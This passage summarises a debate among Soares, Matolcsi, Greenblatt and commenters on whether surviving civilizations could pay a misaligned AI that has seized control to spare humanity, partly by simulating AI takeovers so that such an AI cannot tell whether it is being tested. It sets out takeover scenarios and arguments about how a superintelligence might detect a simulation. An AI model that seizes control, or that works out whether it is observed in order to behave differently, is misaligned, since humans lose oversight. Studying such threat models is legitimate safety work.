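The surviving share rises as the branch point moves back, so the resources available for rescue depend on which survivors provide them. Soares described a trade-off in which survivors whose branch split from ours just before the takeover are nearly the same people as the dead and care about them most, but hardly any exist. Survivors whose branches split off long ago are more numerous, but they have far more dead civilizations to save and less reason to favour ours.

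People may not regard their counterparts in other quantum branches as themselves. Soares had seen a friend toss a quantum coin for a treat, lose, and mourn that somebody else would get to eat it. Greenblatt was more hopeful about people who are already middle-aged, because anyone over 50 is alive in both of two branches that split 35 years ago and may care about the other versions of themselves and their children.

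Matolcsi answered that distant survivors also have many successful branches to pay from, so that only the ratio of successes to failures matters. The payment condition supports him, because it already counts every failed branch in the group. Distance matters mainly through the fraction of their resources that survivors are willing to give. When *p* is small, they can cover the cost if

*p* × fraction they will give ≥ *c*

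As an invented example, suppose that 10⁻¹² of the branches that split from ours a year ago succeed, and that their people would give a tenth of their resources. They can pay for one two-thousandth of a year's delay. If 1% of the branches that split off fifty years ago succeed, and their people would give a millionth of their resources, they can pay fifty times the price of a year's delay. Near-strangers can therefore do more to rescue us than devoted near-copies of us, if they succeed in a much larger share of branches.

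Greenblatt extended the group to all evolved life. He supposed that it controls 1% of all universes by weight and gives a millionth of its resources, which is again fifty times what is needed to make up for a year's delay. Soares was willing to assume the 1%, but he doubted that aliens would give a millionth to saving other species in general when they could help civilizations closer to their own. Greenblatt also considered only the civilizations that now look about as competent as ours. He thought that more than 0.1% of them would keep control even if alignment turned out to be very hard. With a share of 0.1%, survivors could make up for a year's delay with one part in five million of their universe. Soares replied that the whole group might fail together, because much of the failure he expected came from cases where alignment is far beyond civilizations like ours.

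### Civilizations that never existed

Soares had another objection to relying on distant survivors. They would struggle to tell civilizations that died from ones that never existed.

He illustrated the problem with dath ilan, a fictional world whose people are much better than we are at handling such dangers. Suppose that one branch in a billion resembles dath ilan and succeeds, and that the rest resemble Earth and fail. Each successful civilization could toss 30 quantum coins to choose one of the billion dead ones, then spend a millionth of its resources on that one. The coins fall differently in different branches, so between them the survivors would cover all the dead. On average, each failed branch would receive

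10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁵

of a universe. Soares gave an even lower figure, one in a quintillion, and still considered it enough to keep the lights on. A payment of 10⁻¹⁵ would buy a billion star systems, though less than three minutes' delay.

But the survivors have no list of the dead to choose from. They can only imagine civilizations that seem plausible, most of which may not exist in any branch of significant weight. Soares compared the problem to a gas that starts in one corner of a box and spreads out. It is easy to make up a plausible arrangement of the molecules as they are now, but far harder to make up one that, like the real arrangement, would return to the corner if time ran backwards.

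Soares measured the survivors' remaining uncertainty in bits, each equivalent to one more coin toss. On his argument, every extra bit halves the value of their offer, because it halves the chance that they have picked a civilization that really died. With *b* extra bits, the condition becomes

*x* ≥ 2ᵇ × *c*(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

He guessed that at least 50 bits would remain even if the survivors spent the resources of whole stars on the problem. Rescue would then take about 10¹⁵ times as many resources, so even if the people of dath ilan gave up everything they owned, they could not quite buy one star for each failed branch. He also thought that 1,000 bits might easily remain, in which case even a surviving share of 20% would buy practically nothing.

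The commenter quetzal_rainbow raised a similar problem about the AIs' aims. If it takes 100 bits to describe what an AI wants, survivors who tried to offer planets to every possible AI would run out. Matolcsi replied that no single branch has to make every offer. Survivors can use quantum randomness to choose one set of aims, with probability proportional to how often AIs with those aims arise. If one failed branch in 2¹⁰⁰ contains a particular kind of AI, then one successful branch in 2¹⁰⁰ compensates that kind, and the ratio of what the AI receives to what it gives up stays the same.

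His answer about dead civilizations was that the AI is as ignorant as the survivors. Suppose half of all branches succeed, an AI takes over in the rest, and each successful branch runs two simulations of an AI takeover. There are then two simulated takeovers for every real one, so a young AI that knows only this should give itself a two-thirds chance of being in a simulation. It then learns that gravity on its planet is 9.8 metres per second squared, that the inhabitants have two eyes, and that its maker is called Sam Altman. Any such set of details is improbable, but the AI can't tell whether those details are less probable in a simulation than in reality, so its estimate should stay at two-thirds.

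If Matolcsi is right, the survivors don't need to simulate the particular AI they hope to influence. He imagined two AIs, one that wants paperclips and one that wants corkscrews. One of them is in a simulation, but neither knows which. Each can give up a planet, and the simulated one will receive ten real planets if it does. Both should accept, including the real one, which nobody has simulated.

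### What Soares conceded

Soares gave up part of his objection while he and Matolcsi were drafting the terms of their bet. He conceded that the survivors' choices need not be more uncertain, in the relevant sense, than the real distribution of civilizations. Survivors might even avoid guessing by watching for real aliens in their territory who were about to launch a misaligned AI, hiding from that AI, and rewarding it if it spared its makers.

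He also conceded that a wide spread of guesses would not ruin the offer. If the simulations are convincing and the simulated AIs want the same sorts of things as the real ones, AIs that accept end up with more resources overall than AIs that refuse, and the extra factor of 2ᵇ disappears from the condition.

Soares still thought the scheme amounts to a sale to local aliens, because the aliens achieve nothing by hiding from the AI. They could arrive openly, buy the AI's makers for one star and give them another, instead of secretly watching the AI and giving it two stars for leaving one to its makers. He thought this made it clearer that people should expect a strange future more than a pleasant one, since the buyers might want humans for their own purposes. But he accepted that the share of buyers who were honouring something like a contract was not vanishingly small.

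Another commenter, dxu, doubted that Soares should have conceded. dxu argued that if the survivors choose from a very wide range of imagined worlds, almost none of the worlds in that range exist anywhere, even as simulations. A perfect reasoner could tell an excellent simulation from a flawless one, and could work out which worlds physics is likely to produce. If it found itself in one of those worlds, and no survivors had simulated that exact world, it would correctly conclude that it was not in a simulation. But dxu admitted it was unclear how far the argument applies to reasoners with limited abilities.

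Soares agreed that a superintelligence would be hard to fool, and that survivors who couldn't fool it would have much less to bargain with. He thought this hardly mattered, because they could still use real aliens.

Matolcsi's proposal also avoids some of the difficulty by rewarding an AI only if it commits to sparing humans before it becomes much smarter or better informed. Another commenter, gb, pointed out that such an AI would have to commit before gathering evidence about how likely humans were to solve alignment. It should then use the average surviving share, which is about 0.56% after a failure in the threshold model. At that share, survivors could pay for a year's delay with about one part in 28 million of their universe. In the same model, an AI that learned how hard alignment was before deciding would usually conclude that the survivors could not pay for even a single star.
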